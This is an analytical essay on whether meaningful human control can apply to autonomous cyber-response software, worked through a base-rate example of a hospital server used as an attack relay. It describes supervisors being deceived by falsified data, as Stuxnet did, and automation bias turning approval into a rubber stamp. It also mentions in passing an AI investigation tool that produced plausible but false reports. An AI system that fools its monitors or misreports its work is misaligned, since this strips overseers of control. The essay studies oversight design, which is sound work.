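Users of a physical weapon may see the target through a camera, or only as a symbol on a radar screen. Boulanin and colleagues note that this difference affects how well users understand what is happening. Cyber operators never have a view comparable to the camera's. They know a foreign computer through the data it returns and the software that interprets it, and either may mislead them.

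An attacker can badly mislead the people supervising a system by falsifying the data they see. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) describes how Stuxnet recorded normal sensor readings at the Iranian plant, then showed them to staff while the centrifuges were breaking apart. An attacker who controls a server could similarly deceive a ministry's cyber response software by making an innocent company's machine look like the machine directing the attack.

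Margulies proposes two precautions. A state should conduct reconnaissance to map an adversary's network before any attack, because there will be no time afterwards. It should also have at least one separate system monitor the autonomous system's work. The second precaution is easy to add, but it will not catch a deception if both systems rely on the same false data.

Margulies argues that this sort of reconnaissance, a form of cyber espionage, is required where feasible. A government that took human control seriously would then have to break into more foreign computers in peacetime, to understand them in case it ever had to attack them. Other governments might well mistake this for preparation for an attack. It also would not solve the problem of relays, because the ministry can map a known adversary's networks but not every computer in the world that an adversary might use as a relay.

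The model of human control used for physical weapons fails here because nobody can understand the situation of an unfamiliar server in the second before software disables it. A crew, by comparison, can learn enough about a district in an afternoon to judge whether to send a Harpy loitering munition there. Limits on the software cannot supply the missing knowledge. At most, they can make the software wait until a person has found out more.

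### The ability to stop

An operator's ability to stop a physical weapon usually depends on a radio link and on how long a command takes to arrive. Boulanin and colleagues put this delay at milliseconds to minutes. They also describe fail-safe mechanisms that make a weapon stop, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves its permitted area.

How much control people keep over a cyber tool depends largely on where the software runs. If the ministry's program stays on the ministry's own machines and sends commands to a foreign server, staff can stop it by cutting the connection. If it installs code on the foreign server, the ministry may lose control of that code at once. Buchan and Tsagourias give Stuxnet as the extreme case, because its operators could not communicate with it once it was inside a network with no internet connection.

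A cyber version of this element could therefore require software to run from the defender's own network whenever possible. Code that has to run elsewhere could delete itself unless the ministry kept renewing its permission, which is safer than relying on a stop command that an attacker could block.

Neither measure helps if the software has finished before anyone notices a mistake. Buchan and Tsagourias add that a fast tool may send back so much complex data that its commander cannot supervise it, even with a working link. The ability to stop the software is then useful only between responses. It can prevent the software from taking down a second server by mistake, if the software has to pause after the first.

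### Accountability

Software can keep better records than a missile can. It can log which data it used, which target it chose and who switched it on, and Kang and colleagues would require logs that reveal any tampering. If the log also named the official who approved the limits, it would meet much of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. The official's signature alone would not be enough, because the condition also requires the official to have understood what the software could do.

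They observe that responsibility can also lie with designers. A pilot must check that an aircraft's automatic systems will let him do his duty, but he relies on the engineers who built them. The same would apply to an official who trusted a developer's assurance that the software could recognise a relay.

Under the criminal law doctrine of command responsibility, military commanders are liable if they fail to prevent or punish war crimes by their subordinates. Buchan and Tsagourias propose treating an autonomous cyber weapon as a subordinate. A commander who could direct, monitor and deactivate the weapon would have effective control of it. If the weapon sent an alert that it was about to attack a civilian network and the commander let it go ahead, a court could infer that the commander knew about the attack.

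They accept that no court could infer that a commander knew if the reports were incomplete or unmanageably long, or if the attack followed within nanoseconds. On its own, this limit would reward commanders for buying tools that nobody can supervise. The treaty that set up the International Criminal Court partly solves this problem because it also covers commanders who should have known.

The advocacy group Article 36 would object to comparing a machine to a subordinate. It warns against treating machines as agents that can obey or break the law, since the law addresses only people. Command responsibility is also limited to war crimes and other grave international crimes, so it would rarely apply to a ministry that disabled a foreign company's server in peacetime.

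Accountability inside the responsible state carries over well to cyber operations. The larger difficulty is accountability to the people harmed, which does not carry over unless the state admits what it did. A government can have perfect records of who approved a response while its victims have nobody to hold responsible. A missile strike is hard to hide, and people on the ground can often tell who carried it out, but the owner of a disabled server may never learn which government disabled it. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) adds that research on attributing cyber operations is based on the assumption that a human operator directs each action, which is less true of autonomous tools.

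### When approval becomes a formality

The simplest way to keep a person in control is to ask for their approval before each action, but many people doubt that this works. If an official sees an alert that a server is 97% likely to be hostile, and that the ministry will lose its records unless they approve a response within ten seconds, they will approve it. Doing so is little different from pressing the button in Article 36's second premise. Boulanin and colleagues warn that a weapon may be effectively autonomous if its operators rubber-stamp the machine's choices.

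Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much, would make this worse. Margulies cites the example of doctors who may check a computer's diagnosis only briefly because they believe it is almost always right. Boulanin and colleagues report that automation bias can affect even trained operators, that people struggle to concentrate for long periods, and that they generally perform better in an active role than when supervising.

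Scharre's *Army of None* gives a military example, in which an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet in March 2003, killing both crew. The system had wrongly classified the jet as a missile, and its operators, who had very little time, trusted the classification. None of this evidence comes from people approving cyber operations, so it is uncertain how often they would make the same mistake. But they would have even less time than the Patriot operators and no physical object to look for.

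An attacker could also exploit the procedure by sending traffic through hundreds of relays, leaving the official with hundreds of requests to approve. The rolling text says that states should reduce automation bias "as much as possible", but not how. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026), written for Article 36, takes a stricter position: states should stop using AI to recommend targets until there are international rules, even if a person makes the final decision.

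Developers of defensive tools still seem to find human approval worthwhile. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that 39 of 47 offensive AI systems operated largely without human approval, often in isolated test environments, while defensive systems were much more likely to keep a human checkpoint. The comparison does not show whether people use these checkpoints carefully.

### Control in advance

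One reply is that people do not have to exercise control at the last moment. *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's blog, argues that meaningful control means using whatever human or technical measures are necessary to keep an operation within the commander's intent and the law, whether or not that requires a person in or on the loop. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing the word "control" with "command", partly because close supervision can cancel out the benefits of autonomy.

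Armed forces already control people in advance through rules of engagement, which set out when they may use force. Boddens Hosang, a legal official at the Dutch defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, thinks this system can cope with autonomous weapons and cyber operations. He expects that some rules may eventually have to be written for a specific weapon rather than for its operator. For the ministry's software, such rules could list the permitted computers and actions, cap the number of actions and set an expiry time.

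Setting such limits in advance is a good answer to time pressure. Officials can spend weeks on them, take advice and test them against deception, which is far better than having ten seconds to answer a yes-or-no question.

Limits set in advance cover only what the people setting them foresaw. Boulanin and colleagues argue that earlier human decisions cannot replace measures that let users judge the specific attack, and Article 36 regards programming that judgment into a machine as giving it up. Their objection is strongest when an incoming attack is from a computer that nobody has examined, which is also when autonomous cyber response is most tempting.

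The two methods work better together. Software could act by itself against computers and programs that people had already identified, within limits they had set without time pressure. It would refer anything else to an official, who would have no deadline, and would keep blocking traffic in the meantime. The official would then have few enough cases to consider each one seriously. Attackers could still flood the official with requests, but they would gain little, because the software would not act against a foreign server while a request went unanswered.

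This arrangement makes responses somewhat slower. A government that refused any delay abroad could not honestly claim meaningful human control over its responses to unknown computers, however carefully it drafted the limits.

### Too vague even for drones?

Some critics would reject applying meaningful human control to autonomous cyber response because the concept is unclear even for the weapons it was meant for. Just Security notes that people often consider the phrase vague, impractical and misunderstood. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law complains that the group Article 36 said little about what such control required or how it fitted into international law. The center also reports that Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36, privately called meaningful human control a "political concept" for getting states to negotiate a ban.

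Article 36 has been open about meaning the phrase "meaningful human control" to start a discussion. It argues that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" control would be equally vague until states specified what the term required. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) see some value in the phrase's "constructive ambiguity", which made it easier for governments to talk to each other, but they agree that much remains to be settled.

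In a 2018 post for the ICRC blog, Merel Ekelhof criticizes discussions of meaningful human control for assuming that people control today's military operations and for looking mainly at one operator and one weapon. If that account is wrong, the concept sets a standard that ordinary warfare does not meet. The account fits cyber operations especially badly, because developers, analysts, lawyers and commanders may all shape an operation before anyone launches it.

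The phrase "meaningful human control" is vague, but its elements are much less so. Two officials might never agree on whether an hour of independent operation is "meaningful" control, but they could not reasonably disagree about whether the software had a one-hour limit, whether it could copy itself, or whether anyone had identified the server.

The elements do not provide a threshold, which is a bigger problem for cyber than for drones. Governments have decades of fairly public experience with missile defences and homing munitions, which gives them some shared sense of how much control is normal. Their experience with cyber tools is mostly secret, so there is no common practice from which readers of a cyber rule could work out what "meaningful human control" meant. The rule would have to state its limits explicitly.

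The table sorts the elements by how well they transfer to software that enters or disables foreign computers.

| Element | Does it carry over? | Form it could take for software | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of time | Carries over | Permission that starts with a particular attack and soon expires | Many servers can go down within the limit |
| Accountability within the state | Carries over | A named official who understands the tool, and logs that reveal tampering | The official may sign without understanding |
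| Choice of target | Carries over if redefined | A specific program on a computer that a person has identified | False origins; shared servers |
| Limits of place | Carries over if redefined | A list of permitted computers, a cap on their number and no self-copying | Addresses change hands; damage can spread from a permitted computer |
| Predictable effects | Carries over if redefined | A short list of actions tested on copies of the target | Nobody knows what an unfamiliar server does |
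| Ability to stop | Carries over if redefined | Software that runs from the defender's network and pauses between responses | A finished action; code left on a foreign machine |
| Understanding of an unfamiliar target | Does not carry over | None: the software has to wait for a person | There is no time to investigate at machine speed |
| Keeping civilians out of the area | Does not carry over | None outside the defender's own network | Civilians and attackers share the same machines |
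| Accountability to those harmed | Does not carry over | None unless the state admits its role | Victims may never learn who was responsible |

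## A worked case: responding to an attack relayed through a foreign hospital

Suppose the ministry's security tools produce 10,000 alerts a day, and 1 in 1,000 comes from a real attack. Software flags the alerts it classes as attacks. It catches 99% of the real attacks but also flags 1% of the harmless alerts. These figures and all later ones about the ministry are illustrative.

### How many flags are correct

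On an average day, 10 alerts come from real attacks and 9,990 do not. The software flags 9.9 real attacks (99% of 10) and 99.9 harmless events (1% of 9,990). The share of flags that are correct is therefore:

9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 99.9) ≈ 9%

About ten of every eleven flags from software that sounds 99% accurate are wrong. People tend to expect a much better result because they forget how rare real attacks are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined an office whose computers logged a million events a day, 20 of them from intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be right, a detector that caught all 20 would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 100,000 harmless events.

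If the ministry cuts its false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01%, the software flags about one harmless event a day instead of 100, and the share of its flags that are correct rises from about 9% to about 91%. The detection rate affects this share much less. If the software caught only 70% of attacks and still flagged 1% of harmless events, the share would fall only from 9% to 7%.

Real attacks may account for fewer than the assumed 1 in 1,000 alerts. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 14.4 million alerts at an American supercomputing centre between 2020 and 2022. Only 0.01% came from successful attacks, and nearly all of those came from a single break-in. If 1 in 10,000 of the ministry's alerts were real and the false-alarm rate stayed at its original level, only 1% of its flags would be correct.

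But another 27% of the centre's alerts came from attacks that failed. If the ministry had the same mix and counted failed attempts as real attacks, about 97% of its flags would be correct. Counting this way makes sense when the response is to block an address, but shutting down a server abroad over a few failed password attempts made from it would be hard to justify.

### How long people need to check them

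Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *SherAgent* that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one serious alert. At 15 minutes each, the ministry's 110 or so daily flags would take about 27 hours, or most of an eight-hour shift for four people. With the lower false-alarm rate, they would take under three hours.

The 15-minute figure could be too low. In *From Hype to ROI*, Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) draw on their own experience to allow 10 minutes for a minor alert, 30 for a medium one and 60 for a serious one, including the time to write up the result.

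| Assumptions | Flags a day | Share correct | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 110 | 9% | 27 hours |
| False-alarm rate of 0.01% | 11 | 91% | 2.7 hours |
| Detection rate of 70% | 107 | 7% | 27 hours |
| One real attack in 10,000 alerts | 101 | 1% | 25 hours |
| Four-minute reviews | 110 | 9% | 7.3 hours |

Intruders may move too fast for a 15-minute review. According to the security company CrowdStrike (2026), criminals who broke into a network in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer to another, and the fastest took 27 seconds. To finish within 29 minutes, a reviewer would have to start almost at once. In the starting case, a new flag arrives every 13 minutes, so one reviewer working around the clock would be more than three hours behind by the end of the first day. With the lower false-alarm rate, a flag arrives about every two hours,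 so the reviewer is usually free to start right away.

Even an immediate review could be too slow to stop an attack by an AI agent. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports that an AI agent completed an attack on one of Amazon's decoy systems in 12 minutes and 42 seconds.

But these times measure how fast an intruder moves inside the victim's network, so they show how quickly the ministry must isolate its own machines, not how quickly it must disable a server abroad.

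AI could also speed up the reviews. The tool that Li and colleagues built takes under four minutes per alert and succeeded in 92.2% of their tests. Its predecessor at the same company had a high reported success rate, but a manual audit found that only 64.7% of its investigations were correct, largely because it had produced plausible but false reports. Both tools work from the defender's own logs, which would not show what a foreign server is used for.

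### A correct flag and the wrong target

Suppose that one of the day's real attacks passes through a hospital's server in a third country. The attacker has broken into the server and is using it as a relay, while the hospital still uses it to send laboratory results to its wards. The software correctly flags the attack, since malicious traffic is coming from the server's address. If the software then shuts the server down, the wards lose their results and the attacker switches to another relay.

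Snowden gave a similar example when he described MonsterMind, the alleged American strike-back programme. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, he said someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital". Better detection might reveal the faked origin in his example. The ministry's case is harder because the hospital's server really is sending the traffic.

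Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% removes about 99 mistaken flags a day, but the system would still correctly flag the hospital's server, because the attack came through it. If half of all real attacks came through innocent people's computers, the ministry would have about 11 flags a day: five for attackers' own machines, five for relays and one for a harmless event. About 91% of the flags would be correct, but only 45% would point to an attacker's computer.

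The supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied was once used to attack others, as the hospital is here. At 3:42 one morning in November 2021, an attacker got into one of its servers through a database account with no password. Two minutes later the server was scanning other computers on the internet, and it then tried thousands of times to guess their passwords. An analyst cut it off at 7:11. Anyone who struck back at the source of the attack before then would have hit a research centre.

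Hospitals are realistic targets for such break-ins. Columbus reports that an attacker using AI agents compromised at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations in 2026. However, CrowdStrike, which traced the campaign, described stolen credentials and medical records but no use of the organisations' systems to relay attacks.

### Approval of each act

An official who has to approve every action against a foreign computer needs about 15 minutes to confirm that the attack is real, and then might need another two hours to find out what the server does. The address may be registered to an internet provider, in which case someone has to reach the provider and then the hospital.

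If the official can take that long, they learn that the server belongs to a hospital and leave it running. The ministry keeps blocking the server's traffic in the meantime. If the official must answer within 29 minutes, they know the attack is real but probably not who owns the server, and they may well approve the shutdown.

Approval also can't make up for a poor detector. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate alerts, suggests that experienced analysts under time pressure typically recognise 85–90% of real attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. If the ministry's officials performed at the top of both ranges, they would approve action on about nine real attacks and 20 harmless events a day, so fewer than a third of their approvals would be right. With the lower false-alarm rate, about 98% would be right, if the remaining false alarms were no harder to spot. The AI agent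 in the test was better than people at recognising attacks but no better at rejecting false alarms.

None of these reviewers would save the hospital if they only had to decide whether an attack was real. The approval procedure also has to require them to find out who owns the computer and what depends on it.

Even careful reviewers reject some real attacks by mistake. In a model in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026), having analysts review every alert instead of 12% of them cuts the false-alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%, but it also lowers detection from 97.1% to 88.5%. The ministry can accept lower detection more easily when deciding whether to act abroad, because a mistaken rejection still leaves the block in place.

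Japan has had a real system of this kind since 1 October 2026, when its police and armed forces became able to enter and neutralise servers used in attacks (TV Asahi, *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置*, 2026). An independent panel authorises these actions beforehand, according to Digital Watch's *Japan approves preemptive cyberdefence law*. But when the law was still a bill, Dark Reading reported that officers could act without explicit approval if time was short.

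*New Legislation Signals Japan's Shift to "Active" Cyber Defense* explains that the powers extend to relay servers in a limited set of urgent situations. They could therefore be used on a hospital's server, and the exception for urgent cases would apply when officers had the least time to find out who owned it. Officers might still avoid disrupting the hospital by removing the attacker's program and leaving the server running.

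Inside the ministry, the approving official should answer for a mistake if they had time to check. If a rule forced them to decide in 29 minutes, the person who wrote the rule is at least as responsible.

### Advance permission for a narrow class of acts

The ministry could instead let its software act alone, but only against listed computers that analysts have already identified as the attackers' own, and only to stop a particular malicious program. The officials have weeks to approve the list. When the attack comes, the software can respond in under a second without further permission.

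The hospital is not on the list, so the software blocks its traffic, leaves the server alone and refers the case to an official. The people who approved the list did not need to know the hospital existed. A broader permission, such as one covering any server that sends attack traffic, would let the software act just as fast but would shut down the hospital's server.

A narrow list also largely solves the base-rate problem. Suppose four of the day's alerts involve listed computers and two of those are real attacks. At the original false-alarm rate of 1%, about 99% of the flags for listed computers would be correct. This is because real attacks are much more common among the alerts on which the software may act, not because the software has improved.

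The drawback is that the software can respond abroad to only two of the day's ten real attacks. The ministry can only block the other eight unless an official approves something more. Most flags would not need a 15-minute review, because a mistaken block usually does little harm. At the supercomputing centre, an automatic system blocked the addresses behind about 45% of alerts. Roughly two in five of those alerts were harmless, many of them caused by security companies' authorised tests. The centre could tolerate that error rate for blocking, but it would be unacceptable for disabling other people's servers.

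If the list is wrong, perhaps because a listed address now belongs to another business, the officials who approved and maintained it should answer for the error. If the software acts outside the list, more of the responsibility falls on its developers and testers.

### Supervision with a veto

Under a veto system, a supervisor has 60 seconds to stop the software before it shuts down the server. The supervisor sees an address, a description of the traffic and the software's assessment. Checking the attack and the server would take more than two hours, so the hospital will probably lose its server unless the supervisor happens to recognise the address or vetoes anything unfamiliar.

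Giving the supervisor three hours would probably save the hospital, but it would remove most of the speed that makes a veto attractive. The software would still act if the supervisor was asleep or busy, whereas a system that requires approval would wait. This matters because attacks at the supercomputing centre began more often outside working hours, while staff discovered most of them during the working day, especially between 8 and 10 a.m.

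Improving the detector could make the supervisor less alert. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites research in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails as those emails became rarer. A supervisor who rarely sees the software make a mistake may likewise miss one that would affect a hospital, although the research did not test people supervising counterattacks.

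The supervisor is formally responsible for failing to use the veto. But nobody can do two hours of checks in a minute, so most of the responsibility belongs to the officials who chose the 60-second limit.

| | Approval of each act | Advance permission for a narrow class | Supervision with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | As long as the official needs, unless a rule sets a deadline | Weeks before the attack | 60 seconds |
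| Time needed | About 2 hours 15 minutes | Enough to identify each listed computer | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| What the person knows | After checking, that the server belongs to a hospital | What the listed computers are | An address and the software's verdict |
| What happens to the hospital | It keeps its server if the official has time to check | It keeps its server because it is not on the list | It probably loses its server |
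| Who should answer inside the ministry | The approving official, or whoever set a deadline | The officials responsible for the list | Mainly whoever set the 60-second limit |

### The numbers that change the verdict

The false-alarm rate largely determines whether the ministry can have people review every flag. It also affects how much good a response must do to be worth the risk. When 9% of flags are correct, the good done by each justified response must be about ten times the harm done by each mistaken one. When 91% are correct, it only needs to be about a tenth of that harm. The rate may be hard to keep low, since CrowdStrike reports that organisations' own AI agents are making malicious activity harder to distinguish from normal activity.

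The risk to the hospital depends mainly on the share of attacks that come through relays and the time an official has to identify a server. A very accurate detector would make the veto system much safer if attackers never used relays. But if they use them often, no improvement in detecting attacks is enough, and the ministry needs either a narrow list or an official with time to check.

The harm done while waiting could also change the verdict. Suppose the hospital's server is also sending commands to destructive software that wipes 100 organisations' networks every hour. The software would wipe 200 networks during a two-hour check, and blocking traffic at the ministry would not protect any of them. An official could reasonably approve stopping the attacker's program before learning who owned the server, provided the ministry could do this without shutting the server down. If a shutdown were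 the only option, the official would have to weigh the 200 networks against whatever the unidentified server might be supporting, possibly a hospital.
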